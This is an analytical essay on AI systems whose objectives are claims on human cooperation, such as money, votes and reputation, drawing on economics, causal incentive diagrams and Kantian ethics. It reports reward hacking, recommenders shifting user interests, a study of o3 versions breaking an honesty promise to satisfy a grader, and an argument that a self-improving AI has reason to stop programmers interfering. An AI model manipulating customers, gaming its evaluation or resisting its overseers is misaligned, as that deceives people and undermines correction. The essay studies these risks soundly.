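# Objectives that are claims on human cooperation: money, votes and reputation as goals for AI systems

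## What money, votes and reputation have in common

A claim on cooperation is a quantity that is valuable because of what other people will do for its holder. Money is the clearest example, since a person with enough of it can get strangers to bake bread or mend a roof. Similarly, officials obey the candidate who won the votes, and customers trust a firm with a good reputation. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make such a quantity the objective of their systems. An objective is whatever people train or instruct a system to maximize, such as games won for a chess program. A system with money or votes as its objective succeeds by getting people to act. It can serve them, by giving them something they would still value if they knew all the facts, or it can influence them through persuasion, deception or pressure.

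### A test for claims on cooperation

One question separates these quantities from others: what would remain of the thing if everyone stopped responding to it?

A banknote that nobody will accept is just a strip of printed paper, and a bank balance that nobody honours is just a number in a database. A gold coin that nobody accepts as money still has some use, because the metal resists rust and conducts electricity, so how much something's value depends on other people's cooperation can be a matter of degree.

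Votes depend on people's cooperation much as banknotes do. If a candidate wins by a hundred thousand votes and the police, the civil service and the taxpayers all carry on as though no election had happened, the candidate governs nobody, even though the tally still exists. Votes depend on people twice, since voters have to cast them and then everyone else has to honour the count.

Reputation leaves even less behind. A surgeon's reputation consists of what other people believe about the surgeon, and once they stop believing it, nothing of the reputation remains, though the surgeon is as skilled as before. A five-star average might stay up on a web page, but it is only the ledger, the record in which someone counts a claim, and it can remain after the claim is gone.

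Attention is an odd case because it is already something people do, so it drops to zero if they stop. Publishers and politicians value it mostly because some of the people who look go on to buy or vote.

Some objectives are not claims on human cooperation, because a system's score on them doesn't depend on how anyone responds. One example is making as many paperclips as possible, the goal of the AI in a famous thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If everyone lost interest in paperclips, the pile would still be there and each one would still hold sheets of paper together. Similarly, a proved theorem stays proved if no mathematician ever reads it, and a room that an air conditioner has cooled to 18 degrees stays at 18 degrees whatever anyone thinks of it. This doesn't make such objectives safe. Bostrom's story is about a catastrophe, and a system that pursued one of these objectives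 might still seek money or power as a means.

A small change can turn a physical objective into a claim on human cooperation. If a factory's objective changes from the number of paperclips it makes to the revenue from selling them, its objective is now money, even if it runs the same machines.

### Older accounts of the same dependence

The idea that riches and reputation are worth what they get others to do is at least as old as the seventeenth century. In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*, the tenth chapter of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) defined a person's power as the present means to some future good. He separated natural powers, such as strength, from instrumental ones, such as riches, reputation and friends, which help their owner to acquire more. He explained why the instrumental ones count as power by describing their effects on other people. Riches are power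 if their owner is generous, because generosity brings friends and servants; a miser's riches bring only envy. A reputation for power is itself power, because people who need protection gather around whoever has it. A person's worth is therefore a kind of price, "a thing dependant on the need and judgement of another". The same good general fetches a high price in wartime and a much lower one in peace.

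Hobbes also wrote that any quality that makes many people love or fear a man is power, and so is the mere reputation for that quality. He counted eloquence as power because it looks like prudence, but called the sciences small powers because only people who already know some science can recognize it in others. So a mathematician's standing depends on an audience, even though a theorem holds without one.

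In *Of the Real and Nominal Price of Commodities*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith partly accepted Hobbes's view that wealth is power. He argued that a great fortune directly brings purchasing power, a command over other people's labour or its produce, but does not by itself bring political or military power. In his account, the size of a fortune is exactly proportional to the purchasing power it gives its owner.

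Smith gave a good example of how a recorded sum of money can stay the same while what it can buy shrinks. An Elizabethan law required colleges to reserve a third of the rent on their leases in corn and the rest in money. By Smith's day, silver had lost so much value that the corn third brought in nearly double what the other two-thirds did. The money rents had lost almost three-quarters of their worth, though the figures in the leases hadn't changed.

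Smith also saw payment as a form of persuasion. Liberty Matters' *Practicing Oratory on Others* quotes student notes from a March 1763 lecture in which he traced trade to the natural inclination to persuade. According to the notes, offering a shilling is really "offering an argument to persuade one to do so and so". The argument is usually honest, since the person offered the shilling does want it. But on this view, paying people and persuading them are both ways to get them to act, and a system whose objective is measured in money can use either.

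The philosopher John Searle took up the question of how a piece of paper comes to command anything, which neither Hobbes nor Smith explained in these chapters. In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle (2015) contrasted a knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, with a twenty-dollar bill, which does its job only because people collectively accept its status as money. He called the bill's kind of job a status function, and put government, property and marriage in the same class. The status brings rights, duties and permissions, which give people reasons to act whether or not they want to. For example, a president who loses an election has a duty to leave, even if he or she hates doing so. "Cooperation" therefore has to cover grudging compliance as well as goodwill.

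Not everyone accepts Searle's account. Mäki (2021), in *Reflections on the Ontology of Money*, argued that money depends on a larger institutional structure, and that collective belief or acceptance cannot explain it. Searle was writing against Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala, who explain institutions partly as equilibria, patterns that each person sticks to because the others do. This disagreement doesn't affect the test, which depends on whether people respond, whatever their reasons. If Mäki is right, the responses that matter most may be those of courts, banks and tax offices rather than a belief that shoppers share, but money would still buy nothing once all of them stopped responding.

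The sociologist Talcott Parsons went furthest in treating these as the same kind of thing. In *The Concept of Influence* (1963), he described money as a symbolic medium, in effect a specialized language, and held that political power and influence are media of the same general type. By influence he meant a general capacity to persuade, which can work even when people lack the detailed information behind a claim. A patient who takes a famous doctor's word without looking at the studies is responding to influence in this sense. It is close to reputation, and much narrower than the usual sense of influence, which covers any effect on what people believe, want or do.

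The political scientist David Baldwin thought that Parsons had blurred an important distinction. In *Money and Power* (1971), he argued that power is a relation in which one person gets another to do something, whereas money is only a means of bringing such a relation about. Robinson Crusoe could have no purchasing power until Friday arrived, however many coins he had saved from the wreck. Baldwin seems right, and his distinction sharpens the definition by separating the claim someone holds from the cooperation they may or may not get with it. A claim can be better or worse depending on how reliably it works, what it can obtain and from whom. Baldwin noted, for example, that an American quarter does not work in a French vending machine.

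### Where they differ

Money is transferable. A baker can spend a customer's coin on shoes, and the shoemaker doesn't need to know who the customer was. People also accept money from strangers, and a holder can accumulate it almost without limit.

In an ordinary election, each voter casts one vote per contest, officials count it once, and the totals decide who takes office. Unlike money, the winner's surplus votes can't be saved for the next election or given to someone else. A vote for one candidate is also a vote that the rivals don't get, whereas two shops can both do well in the same year.

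A reputation is specific to its holder. A surgeon can lend their name to a clinic but can't sell their reputation to another surgeon, because people believe that *this* surgeon is good. Unlike money, a reputation isn't used up when its holder relies on it, though a single exposed lie can destroy it.

Money, votes and reputation also differ in how well anyone can measure them. Baldwin calculated that in an economy with 500,000 goods and no money, each good would have 499,999 prices. Money removes this problem because people have agreed to state the value of everything else in terms of it. Political power has no such unit because, Baldwin argued, people have never agreed to express all its ingredients in terms of one of them. The ingredients themselves, such as votes and soldiers, are as easy to count as pigs and dollars. Reputation is harder still to measure because it consists of many people's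 beliefs, so anyone who wants a number for it has to use a stand-in such as a star rating or a follower count.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reinforcement learning

A proxy is an objective that designers use in place of what they actually want. For example, a school wants its pupils to learn but can't see learning directly, so it relies on exam results.

Proxies tend to stop being good measures once people aim at them. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Searle describes a case that fits. Under the US Homestead Act of 1862, anyone who lived on a plot of 160 acres, built a house there and farmed the land for five years became its owner. The Act was meant to create small family farms, but several members of one family would apply for adjacent plots and end up with a single large farm. The number of successful applicants had looked like a fair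 measure of the number of small farms, but it stopped being one when families learned what the rule rewarded.

A machine can learn to cheat without intending to. Reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more likely when a higher score, called the reward, follows it. Suppose a program writes marketing emails and receives a reward for every sale. It tries many subject lines, and training makes the ones that precede sales more frequent. One line may work because the product suits the reader, and another because it gives a false deadline. The reward is the same in both cases, so training strengthens both.

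Goodhart's law applies to any proxy, including physical ones. A cooling system that scores by thermometer could chill the thermometer and leave the room hot. What is peculiar to claims on cooperation is where the weak point sits. The measure moves when people act, so the cheap trick is a trick on a person. (Causal diagrams, which trace what a score depends on, make this exact.)

### The proposal to learn from profit, sales and likes

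Objectives of this type are already common. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to refine a language model, rewards the model for answers that human raters prefer, which makes approval the objective. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued that AI systems are running out of high-quality human data to learn from, and that a system trained on human ratings cannot discover a strategy that is better than its raters can appreciate. They proposed "grounded" rewards instead, which come from the consequences of the system's actions. A health assistant might learn from a user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and an agent working on global warming from measurements of carbon dioxide.

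Silver and Sutton then listed about two dozen quantities that could serve. The list includes distance, speed, energy consumption and climate metrics. It also includes profit, sales, visits, stocks, likes and income, each of which is either a claim on cooperation or a direct count of people's responses. A few others are hard to place. Exam results measure what a student knows, but much of a certificate's value depends on how employers respond to it, and "power" could mean physical power, measured in watts, or the social power Hobbes described.

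The two men count a like as grounded, which is reasonable for their purposes because a like is a real event that follows from what the system did. But their distinction between signals from the world and human prejudgement puts a sales figure in the same category as a carbon dioxide reading, even though flattery can influence customers and can't influence carbon dioxide.

Designers might still choose such measures for several reasons. They are cheap to collect, since a shop already records its sales, while an expert who judges outputs charges for the time. They are easy to read, so an owner can compare this month's profit with last month's at a glance. They are also hard to exhaust. A business can nearly always earn more, whereas a chess program can do no better than win, and this room for improvement suits Silver and Sutton's demand for experience that keeps improving a system as it gets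 stronger. Silver and Sutton also cite the argument that even a single reward might produce broad intelligence, because pursuing a simple goal in a complex world takes many different skills. Profit is a good candidate for such a goal, since earning it takes forecasting, bookkeeping and getting people to agree to things.

Like claims on human cooperation, formal proof checking provides rewards that are plentiful and easy to collect. AlphaProof, a mathematical program from Google DeepMind, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. Persuasion can't affect that system's results, but few human purposes can be checked this way.

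Silver and Sutton propose that a separate neural network select and combine reward signals to suit the user's goal, rather than having a system pursue profit alone. For example, "help me learn Spanish" might become a reward based on Spanish exam results. The mixture of signals would change over time in response to the user's satisfaction. They suggest, while conceding that there is no guarantee, that signs of human concern could prompt a change of reward before a paperclip-making system used up the Earth's resources, much as people revise the targets they set each other when they notice someone gaming them.

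The correction might well work for paperclips, since people can see the pile growing, but it looks weaker for sales or likes. This design places user feedback above the measured signals, yet reported satisfaction is also a human response that the system's behaviour can change. A sales agent that misled its customers skilfully enough would leave them satisfied, at least for a while, and their feedback would then give no reason to change the reward.

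## How the incentive comes to run through other people's choices

A program that earns its reward from sales gets nothing unless somebody decides to buy. Researchers draw this kind of dependence in causal influence diagrams to find which things a system could gain by changing. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) defined such a diagram as a graph with three kinds of item: a decision that the system makes, a score that it tries to maximize, and everything else that matters. An arrow from one item to another means that the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop, and none starts at the score.

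### Drawing the diagram

Take a program that sells winter coats by email. Its decision is which email to send. The email affects what a customer believes and wants, such as whether she thinks the coat is warm, so an arrow runs from the decision to her beliefs and wants. Those affect what she does, which in this case is how much she pays the shop, if anything. Her payment affects the shop's revenue, and revenue is the score. The chain looks like this:

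email → beliefs and wants → payment → revenue

The diagram can have more arrows. An email with a discount code changes the price she faces, so another arrow runs directly from the email to the payment. Cold weather makes her want a coat, so an arrow runs from the weather to her wants, but no arrow runs from the email to the weather.

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its score depends on how its decision changes that variable. Everitt and colleagues define this precisely with a thought experiment. Suppose the customer receives the email that the best possible program would send, including its discount code, but has the beliefs that some other email would have produced. If this changes expected revenue, and would do so for every equally good program, the program has a control incentive on her beliefs.

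They also proved a criterion for finding these incentives. In a diagram with a single decision, an instrumental control incentive on a variable is possible exactly when a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from the decision through that variable to the score. A cold snap would sell more coats, but no email can lower the temperature, so the program has no control incentive on the weather. Every email drains a little of the customer's phone battery, but the battery doesn't affect revenue, so the program has no incentive to drain it. The customer's beliefs and her payment both lie on a path from the email to the revenue, so the program can have a control incentive on both.

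Meeting the criterion shows only that an incentive is possible. If this customer deletes every marketing email unread, the path is still in the drawing, but the program gains nothing by trying to change her mind. If there is no path, however, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the method can't compare the strength of two incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram has to know what causes what. The method also covers only one decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole strategy, which makes the restriction less severe. *Discovering Agents* (2022) describes a subtler problem, using a recommender that designers score by the clicks a model of the user predicts instead of by real clicks. Depending on how the designers obtained the user model, the recommender may still adapt to the way its posts change people, even though the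 ordinary diagram shows no path through the user's opinions and so makes the system look safe. The diagram is reliable only if the mechanisms behind the other variables don't depend on anything else in it.

### The only route, or one of several

If we remove the customer's payment from the coat diagram, nothing connects the email to the revenue. The same is true of votes, reputation and any other claim on cooperation. Unless the system can alter the ledger directly, every path from its decision to its score runs through human action.

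Even the profit from cutting costs depends on how other people respond. A factory that uses less electricity makes more profit without having to persuade anyone, but only because the power company sends a smaller bill and the bank honours what is left in the account. These responses are so routine and reliable that nobody would bother trying to influence them.

The diagram for a paperclip factory has a path from the decision to the machine settings and on to the pile of paperclips. It also has paths through people, such as the supplier who sells the wire and the engineer who could switch the machines off. By the criterion, a paperclip maximizer can have a control incentive on both of them. The difference is that it might find a substitute. If it learned to make its own wire, it would lose that reason to persuade the supplier. A coat seller that learned to make its own cloth would still need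 somebody to pay for the coats. (This dependence isn't all bad for people, since a system that needs customers has a reason to keep them around and solvent.)

This analysis does not distinguish service from manipulation. A truthful email about the coat's waterproofing and an email with an invented midnight deadline both work by changing the customer's beliefs, and they follow the same arrows in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues describe a recommender that gets more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, because emotional users are easier to predict. The criterion identifies that incentive, but it would equally identify a recommender's incentive to interest someone in astronomy by showing them good articles about it.

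Adding the coat's quality to the diagram as a separate item, with its own path to the payment, would only partly separate service from exploitation. A company can also change a product to exploit people, as the makers of slot machines do, and influence through beliefs alone is often harmless. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) notes that we don't want to prevent changes in people's preferences that come from good arguments or evidence. To predict which kind of influence a system will use, we need to know how much each kind would advance the system's objective.

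### How a seller divides its effort

Suppose a seller, human or machine, has one unit of effort to spend. It puts q into the quality of its product and p into persuasion, so q + p = 1. Persuasion here means the kind that brings in sales without giving buyers anything they value. The seller's score is

√q + b√p

and the benefit to people is √q. The number b is how well persuasion pays compared with quality. The square roots stand for diminishing returns, since the first hour spent on a coat's lining usually improves it more than the tenth. The formula is an illustration and not an estimate of any real market.

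At the best split, the seller can't gain by moving a little effort from one use to the other. Extra effort raises the score at the rate 1/(2√q) if spent on quality and b/(2√p) if spent on persuasion. Setting these rates equal gives √p = b√q, so p/q = b². Since the two shares add up to 1, q is 1/(1 + b²) and p is b²/(1 + b²). The score is then √(1 + b²) and the benefit is 1/√(1 + b²).

| b | Effort on quality | Effort on persuasion | Score | Benefit to people |
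|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1.118 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 2.236 | 0.447 |

When b rises from 0.5 to 2, the score doubles from 1.118 to 2.236, while the benefit to buyers halves from 0.894 to 0.447. An owner who looked only at the score would conclude that the seller had become twice as good. At b = 0.1, the seller spends only 1% of its effort on persuasion, which reduces the benefit to buyers by about half a percent. The diagram is the same in both cases, so we can't judge from it alone whether to worry.

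Since b is a ratio, a system that gets better at persuasion and at quality by the same factor doesn't change its split. More effort helps people even if the split is bad. With four units of effort, a seller with b = 2 gives people a benefit of 0.894, the same as a seller with b = 0.5 gives with one unit. The four-unit seller would have given them 2 if it had spent all its effort on quality, but customers could still gain from a very productive seller that spends most of its effort on persuading them.

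The conclusion that the seller always gains from some persuasion comes from the square root, which makes the first bit of persuasion extremely productive. If persuasion has constant returns instead, so that the score is √q + bp, the seller does no persuading until b passes 0.5. Above that, quality falls quickly, and at b = 2 the benefit to people is down to 0.25. In a market like this, sellers might look honest for years and then change a lot after a modest improvement in persuasive technique.

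### Buyers who know more, come back, or learn something

In the original formula with b = 2, suppose three-quarters of the buyers see through the persuasion. It works on only a quarter of them, so its payoff falls to 0.5 and the seller returns to spending 80% of its effort on quality. The gullible quarter benefits too, because everyone gets the same better coat. This protection depends on the seller treating everyone alike. A program that can tell buyers apart, and has one unit of effort for each, would spend all of it on quality for the informed buyers and 80% of it on persuasion for the others, whose benefit would drop back to 0.447. Software can personalize easily, so this could matter quite a lot.

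Repeat business has a similar effect. If customers return, and quality brings in sales on each of four visits while a trick works only once, the score becomes 4√q + 2√p. The best ratio of persuasion to quality is then (2/4)², or 0.25, which again means 80% quality. But this requires customers to find out how good the product was. Someone who takes a vitamin pill or buys a thirty-year investment may never know, and the same pitch can then work on every visit. It also requires the score to count later visits. If the owner scores a program on this month's sales, the program has no incentive to keep customers from leaving next month.

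Persuasive messages can also contain useful information. An email might tell a customer that the shop repairs leaking coats for free. To include this, let the benefit to people be √q + i√p, where i is how much they gain from what they learn. With b = 2, if i is above about 0.62, people do better than they would with a seller that never communicated. If i is also 2, the benefit and the score have the same formula, so the seller's best split is also the best one for buyers. If the message leaves people worse off, i is negative and the table overstates the benefit to them.

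The goal of making a profit can produce good or bad behaviour depending on whether customers can judge what they bought, whether they return, and whether the seller's communication informs them. I think these are the cruxes of most disagreements about profit as an objective.

### Rewarding only what someone can measure

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a closely related problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, in which an employer hires someone to do a job with several parts but can measure only some of them. One of their examples was the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test. Some might also cheat, as a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave her geography students the answers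 to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest result is about a contractor who renovates a house. The contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and helpful advice, which the homeowner can't. The paper assumes that the job is worthless if the contractor gives no attention to the unmeasured part, and that the contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how to divide it. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, every hour of careful advice costs the contractor some of the bonus, so all the attention goes to punctuality and the job is worthless. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee with no bonus.

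This is harsher than the effort-split model, where quality also brings in sales and so never drops to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general framework covers milder cases too. If doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measurable one becomes more attractive. That might apply to coats, since it is easier to write a convincing email about a coat that really is warm. The framework also covers an agent who can raise the measure by doing things the employer doesn't want at all, such as manipulating the accounts, which closely resembles empty persuasion.

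The fixed fee works for the contractor because people will often do decent work without a bonus. It doesn't carry over easily to machines, because reinforcement learning needs rewards that differ between outputs to determine which behaviour to strengthen.

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI training in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that the evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter in an output, and that the system has limited resources to divide among all of them. The system puts some weight on the designers' real goal and some weight, λ, on the evaluation. Whenever λ is above zero, the qualities that the evaluation misses get less effort than they should. In their main example, flattery, human raters can't reliably tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one. The reward then gives too much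 weight to satisfaction compared with accuracy, and the system shifts effort towards pleasing the user.

Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, but their proof doesn't show that it is large. The distortion approaches zero as λ does. Their argument about tools is more worrying for business agents. Each tool adds at least one new thing to get right, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities to check and 20 tools give at least 210. An agent that can send emails, set prices and reply to reviews can therefore affect customers in many ways that no one has thought to score.

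### Selection without a plan

Persuasive sellers can come to dominate a market even if none of them works out the best split from the formula and then decides to deceive people. Suppose 1% of sellers use the split that is best when b = 2, out of habit, and the other 99% put everything into quality. The persuasive sellers score 2.236 each and the others score 1. If each group grows in proportion to its score, the persuasive sellers have 36% of the market after five rounds and 97% after ten, although no seller has changed its behaviour or understood why it did well.

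The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued in their book *Phishing for Phools* that real markets often work this way. Kling's *Phools and Their Money* quotes their definition of "phishing" as getting people to do things "in the interest of the phisherman, but not in the interest of the target". Naked Capitalism's *Angling for Dollars* (2015) reproduces their comparison with supermarket checkouts. The lines end up about equally long because each new shopper picks the shortest one, although no one set out to make them equal. Businesspeople similarly look for the best opportunities, so if a human weakness offers unusual profits, somebody will take them.

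In an interview with the IMF (2015), Akerlof traced the idea to a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman told him that psychology starts from the view that humans are error-prone machines, while economics starts from equilibrium, in which someone takes any available profit. Together these imply that businesses will exploit errors wherever doing so is profitable. Akerlof's example was the credit-rating agencies. For a long time, the firms that sought ratings wanted accurate ones and didn't leave over a low one. Once finance became more competitive, a low rating lost the agency business, while investors still relied on the ratings. This raised b in the effort-split model, and the agencies overrated mortgage-backed securities until the crash of 2008.

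A review from the Independent Institute objects that Akerlof and Shiller personify markets. According to the review, self-interest and the willingness to take advantage of others cause manipulation, and markets reward many kinds of ethical behaviour. The complaint about wording is fair, because a market has no intentions, but the argument needs only a few willing sellers and a way for successful sellers to grow. The argument would fail if honest sellers usually grew faster, and sometimes they do. *Phorced to phish*, a game-theoretic reply, found that honesty can be an advantage for traders in some circumstances. Honest traders can win repeat customers, and a rival can make money by exposing a trick. So the claim that markets will exploit every weakness seems too strong to me, and the weaknesses that last are probably those that customers don't discover and rivals can't profitably expose.

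Training can favour influence in the same blind way. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the general rule that training selects a pattern of behaviour to the extent that the pattern leads to actions that cause it to be selected. The marketing program is one example, since it can learn to send false deadlines without any concept of a customer.

Krueger and colleagues showed something like this with very simple learners. They built a game in which one action loses half a point now but adds a whole point in the next round. They set up the learners to maximize only the current round's score, so a learner that worked as intended would avoid that action. Ordinary learners almost always avoided it. The researchers then kept the rewards the same but added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies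 of the best fifth. Large populations now often learned to take the action, because the learners that happened to take it were scoring higher when the learners were compared. Learners trained with Q-learning, another common method, sometimes learned to take it even without this selection step.

The same researchers simulated a news recommender judged on how accurately it predicted clicks. Simulated users grow more interested in whatever topic the recommender puts at the top, and those who dislike what they see stop coming. Adding population-based training improved the predictions sooner, and it also changed users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built the drift in interests into the simulation, so the results don't measure how easily real readers change. They show that engineers can increase a system's influence on people by changing the training procedure without changing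 the objective. The increase appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker learners may look safe only because they predict poorly.

Language models can find such opportunities too. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models on four games, each with a loophole that let them earn reward in an unintended way. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

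### Whether a system learns the incentive

In *User maximization* (2016), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described the worry in very general terms. If designers tell an AI to optimize a quantity that includes an interaction with a user, then "you've just told the AI to optimize the user". His example is an AI that maximizes the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. It can do this by getting better at following instructions or by getting the user to give easier ones. The problem arises because the designers thought of the instructions as fixed, when they are a variable in the quantity the AI maximizes. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* extends this to programmers, since an AI trying to improve itself has a reason to stop them from interfering.

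In a diagram, the user's instructions lie on a path from the AI's decision to its score. Yudkowsky's point also applies to many objectives that aren't claims on cooperation, including the one in his own example. Money, votes and reputation are the extreme case, because the AI's decisions affect its score only through its interaction with people.

Even if all of this is true, a trained system may not try to influence anyone. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward is a tool that shapes a system during training, and that the trained system generally won't come to value reward itself. A robot rewarded for picking up trash may develop habits of noticing trash and picking it up, without caring about the reward. A program rewarded for each sale may likewise just develop a habit of describing coats clearly. Krueger and colleagues also distinguish between having an incentive and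 acting on it. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score, but a learner may be unable to discover the incentive, or may fail to act on it because the behaviour is too hard to learn or because other behaviour scores higher.

This reply is right that a system whose score depends on people doesn't necessarily want to control them. But the system can still influence people in ways it has already stumbled on. A fake deadline works on customers the same way whether it comes from a habit or a goal. The distinction matters most for tricks that never came up in training, because a system that aims at sales can invent them as soon as the opportunity arises, while one with only habits repeats what worked before.

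Recent evidence suggests that some systems learn to aim at satisfying whatever judges them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the automated grader rewards. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

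A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The grader was an automated process, and nobody has shown with this method that a model trained on sales would target customers in the same way. But the result makes it harder to assume that trained systems will have only harmless habits. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can earn high reward without thinking about reward, and they treat reward-seeking as varying between kinds of task.

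It is still uncertain what pushes a system one way or the other. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training should favour reasoning about reward over behaviour that simply happens to earn it. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if such reasoning is rare at first. The intuition is that a habit of writing clear descriptions of coats helps only with selling coats, whereas working out what earns reward helps with every task. If that is right, a general business agent trained on hundreds of different selling jobs is more likely to aim at sales as such than a program trained only to sell coats.

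## When influence treats people merely as a means

A system that seeks money or votes has to use people, as grocers and politicians do. The philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the best-known account of when this becomes wrong. His formula of humanity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* quotes, requires us to treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". By humanity he meant the capacity, in ourselves and in others, to choose ends through reason.

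People can use each other as means without using each other merely as means. O'Neill (2004), in *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief*, gives the example of cashing a cheque. The customer uses the bank teller to get cash, and the teller uses the customer to earn a living. Both agree to their part, so neither uses the other merely as a means. Similarly, a candidate uses voters to win office, and the voters may use her to get a hospital built.

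On the philosopher Samuel Kerstein's account, using someone means intentionally doing something to or with them for the sake of an end, and intending their presence or participation to help achieve it. Anyone who deliberately seeks money, votes or reputation uses people in this sense. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony doesn't use the spectator, because she treats him as an obstacle. A paperclip maximizer that clears people out of its way doesn't use them either, although what it does may be much worse.

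Kant's example is a man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. Kant wrote that the lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment. Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong because the lender can't agree, because he hasn't agreed, or because the borrower exploits the lender's reasoning.

To compare these views, imagine a shopkeeper who gets four customers to buy second-hand bicycles. He informs the first that a bicycle's low gears suit the local hills. He flatters the second by telling her, insincerely, that she has the build of a racing cyclist. He paints over a crack in the frame to hide it from the third. The fourth has left her old bicycle with him for repair, and he threatens to keep it unless she buys another.

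### Could the customer agree?

According to O'Neill, to use someone merely as a means is to involve them in a scheme to which they could not in principle consent. Korsgaard (1986) argues in *The Right to Lie* that people can consent only if they know what is going on and have some power over it. An action fails her test if it works only because the other person is ignorant or powerless.

Telling a customer about the gears passes the test, since it works even when she knows what the shopkeeper is doing. Painting over the crack fails, even if she notices it and buys the bicycle for parts. Knowingly buying a cracked bicycle is a different transaction, so she still hasn't agreed to the deception. Korsgaard makes the same point about a lender who sees through a false promise and hands over the money anyway. He is giving a handout, even if he pretends otherwise. The threat fails because the customer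 can't get her own property back by saying no.

Some customers enjoy a salesman's flattery and know it is part of the sales pitch, so he isn't treating them merely as a means. But if a compliment works only while the customer thinks the salesman means it, he is treating the customer merely as a means, for the same reason as with any other lie.

This test may be too strict. Many people would see nothing wrong with lying about a surprise party to a sister-in-law who can't keep secrets. It may also be too lenient. Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, considers a surgeon who kills a healthy person for organs that will save five others. An extreme altruist could knowingly consent to this, so the action itself doesn't rule out consent. Yet a surgeon who never asked would surely be using the victim merely as a means. Korsgaard could reply that taking organs by force depends on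 the victim's powerlessness, but then the result depends on how we describe the action, which is awkward for a test.

### Did the customer agree?

Kleingeld instead requires actual consent. All four customers said yes to the shopkeeper, so saying yes can't be enough. The consent must be genuine, and the people giving it must understand what end they will serve, how, and what it will demand of them. This rules out consent obtained by deceit or manipulation, so the painted crack fails this test. The threat also fails if consent must be voluntary. The flattered customer's consent is genuine only if the flattery wasn't manipulation, so this reading can't settle her case without a definition of manipulation.

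Kleingeld adds that, to avoid using someone merely as a means, a person must make the use depend on the other's consent as a matter of moral principle. She imagines a genocidal dictator who finds it funny to experiment only on victims who happen to consent. The dictator still uses them merely as means, since she would choose the loudest protesters if she felt like it. Kant discussed a milder case, a shopkeeper who charges children the normal price out of self-interest. On Kleingeld's reading, charging that price is permissible even though the shopkeeper's principle isn't. A sales program that respects refusals only because complaints lower its score resembles that shopkeeper, and its customers lose this protection if complaints stop lowering the score.

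An unconscious patient can't consent, which looks like a problem for this view. Kleingeld replies that a rescuer who simply wants to save someone isn't using them. The reply works less well for a doctor who saves an unconscious patient with an experimental treatment as part of a study. She does use the patient, but few people would blame her.

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked instead whether people could rationally consent, meaning whether they would have sufficient reasons to agree if they knew the facts and had the choice. This test permits some helpful deception, such as tricking a witness into passing on a lie that will save her life. It might also permit the shopkeeper's flattery, if it led the customer to a bicycle she had good reason to buy. But it seems to permit far too much. Suppose a bystander drops a pedestrian through a trapdoor to stop a train that would kill five people.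 The pedestrian might have sufficient reason to agree, because it would save five lives, so the bystander might not be using him merely as a means. Kleingeld objects that Kant never allowed anyone to override a person's actual refusal like this. Her objection matters for AI because a system that relied on rational consent could ignore every refusal it judged mistaken.

Parfit also distinguished people's attitudes from their actions. On his rough definition, we treat someone merely as a means if we use them and regard them as a mere tool, ignoring their well-being and moral claims. He imagined a gangster who sees a barista this way but pays for his coffee, and who seems to do nothing wrong. He also considered a stronger principle, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, that it is wrong even to come close to treating people merely as means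 by giving too little weight to their well-being or moral claims. If Parfit is right about the gangster, a system that cares only about money doesn't wrong every customer it serves, but the danger is that it would mistreat them if that made more money.

### Did the shopkeeper exploit the customer's reasoning?

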